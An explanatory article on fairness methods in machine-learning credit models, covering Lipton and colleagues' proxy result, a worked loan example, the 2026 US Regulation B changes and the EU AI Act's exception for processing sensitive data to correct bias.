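Fairness caps and penalties use group data in training, but the finished model does not use it. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such methods can make decisions depend on irrelevant inputs and harm some of the people they are meant to help.

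In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for 110 loans. The lender knows each person's credit record and whether they have an account with a certain clothing shop. Half the women and a tenth of the men have an account, whatever their credit record, and having one is unrelated to repayment.

| Credit record | Chance of repaying | Men with account | Men without | Women with account | Women without |
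|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 5 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Middling | 90% | 2 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Weak | 70% | 3 | 27 | 30 | 30 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone with a strong or middling record, which is 70 men and 40 women. Suppose the lender trains a model to approve equal numbers of men and women. Only one rule based on record and shop account does so with 110 loans. It approves everyone with a shop account, and everyone else only if they have a strong record.

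| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Women who lose a loan | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or middling record | 70 | 40 | 0 | 102.0 |
| Equal rates, sex hidden at decision time | 55 | 55 | 15 | 95.4 |
| Equal rates, separate cutoffs by sex | 55 | 55 | 0 | 99.0 |

The trained rule refuses 15 women with middling records because they do not shop where many other women shop, and it approves three men with weak records because they do shop there. With separate cutoffs, the lender would instead refuse 15 of the men with middling records and approve 15 of the women with weak ones, choosing at random within each set. No woman would lose a loan, and more borrowers would repay.

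Lipton and colleagues prove that, in general, the most accurate way to narrow an approval gap is to refuse the approved men who are least likely to repay and approve the refused women who are most likely to. A model without sex as an input has to infer it from other inputs, so it can never do better and usually does worse. If the other inputs reveal sex completely, the model can reconstruct it and apply separate cutoffs without using sex openly. Lipton and colleagues think such a model deserves as much legal suspicion as one that does use sex openly.

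The effect varied across their experiments. In simulated hiring data, women had about five years' experience on average and men about 11. A published fairness method brought the hiring rates almost level by favouring applicants with long hair, but it rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience. The researchers also used real applications to a master's programme, relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate discrimination. The method moved 43 people from admission to rejection, including five women. The other inputs predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59.

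On the Taiwan credit data, the method moved the ratio between men's and women's predicted default rates further from equality, from 0.88 to 0.85, and lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%, below the 78% achieved by predicting that nobody defaults. This failure reflects the particular algorithm, which relies on an approximation, more than the theorem.

### What a lender can do about irrelevant inputs

The theorem uses separate cutoffs as its benchmark, but a US lender cannot lawfully use them. In practice, the lender must choose between a model trained with group data and other models, all of which ignore group at decision time. The proof also assumes that the lender knows each person's true chance of repaying, and it does not cover equal opportunity.

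Much of the harm comes from including irrelevant inputs in the training data. In the example, the shop account does not help predict repayment once sex is known, so its safety index is zero and the infogram would reject it. Without the account, the lender could equalise approvals at 110 loans only by refusing some people with strong records and lending to some with weak ones. The gap would remain until the lender found an input that helped identify which people with weak records would repay. Searching only among models trained for accuracy alone also reduces this risk, because such training gives the shop account little weight except by chance.

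Relevant inputs can also cause problems. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) considers how students respond to the admissions method, which favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This puts women who apply in machine learning at a disadvantage, which could help keep that field mostly male.

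### How the 2026 rule changes the risk

Until July 2026, a lender that chose a model for its smaller racial gap could cite the effects test in Regulation B as a reason. The CFPB has now removed the test. Its remaining ban on proxies covers those meant for "advantaging" a group as well as those meant to harm one, so lenders that try to help a group also face legal risk. The shop account closely fits the description of a banned proxy, since it is unrelated to repayment and training gives it weight only so that more women are approved.

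Choosing among models built from ordinary credit inputs is a harder case. A refused applicant could argue that the lender chose the whole model to favour another race. The CFPB's reasoning would help the applicant. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026) reports the agency's concern that disparate impact liability may require lenders to balance their decisions by race and similar traits, which could conflict with the Constitution. The lender could answer, as Kim argues, that removing an unnecessary barrier favours nobody, and that no input in its model stands in for race. Hellman adds that courts are unlikely to apply their strictest review to a neutral tool adopted to benefit a protected group, but she wrote before the 2023 admissions ruling.

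Lawyers who advise lenders still recommend the tests. Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to focus their ECOA work on disparate treatment and proxies but keep analysing disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still require attention to it. A lender can thus face a claim in one market for ignoring a gap and in another for how it closed the gap. The table roughly ranks the risk of a disparate treatment claim.

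| Use of race or sex data | Risk |
|---|---|
| Measuring gaps in a finished model | Low |
| Removing an input that widens a gap and adds little accuracy | Low |
| Choosing among models trained without the data | Unsettled |
| Training with a fairness cap or penalty | Unsettled, and higher if irrelevant inputs gain weight |
| Using an applicant's race or sex in the decision | Illegal under ECOA |

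### The European Union's permission

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, generally forbids processing sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. But the AI Act allows companies that develop high-risk systems, including credit scoring models, to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

To use this permission, the developer must show that it could not correct the bias with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would extend the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

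The exception expressly covers correcting bias as well as measuring it, so European developers have a clearer basis than US lenders for showing builders why a model failed. It does not settle whether a particular correction, such as a separate cutoff for each ethnic group, would itself break equality law. Developers who estimate ethnic origin from surnames would still have to meet the exception's conditions, because the estimates probably count as sensitive data too.
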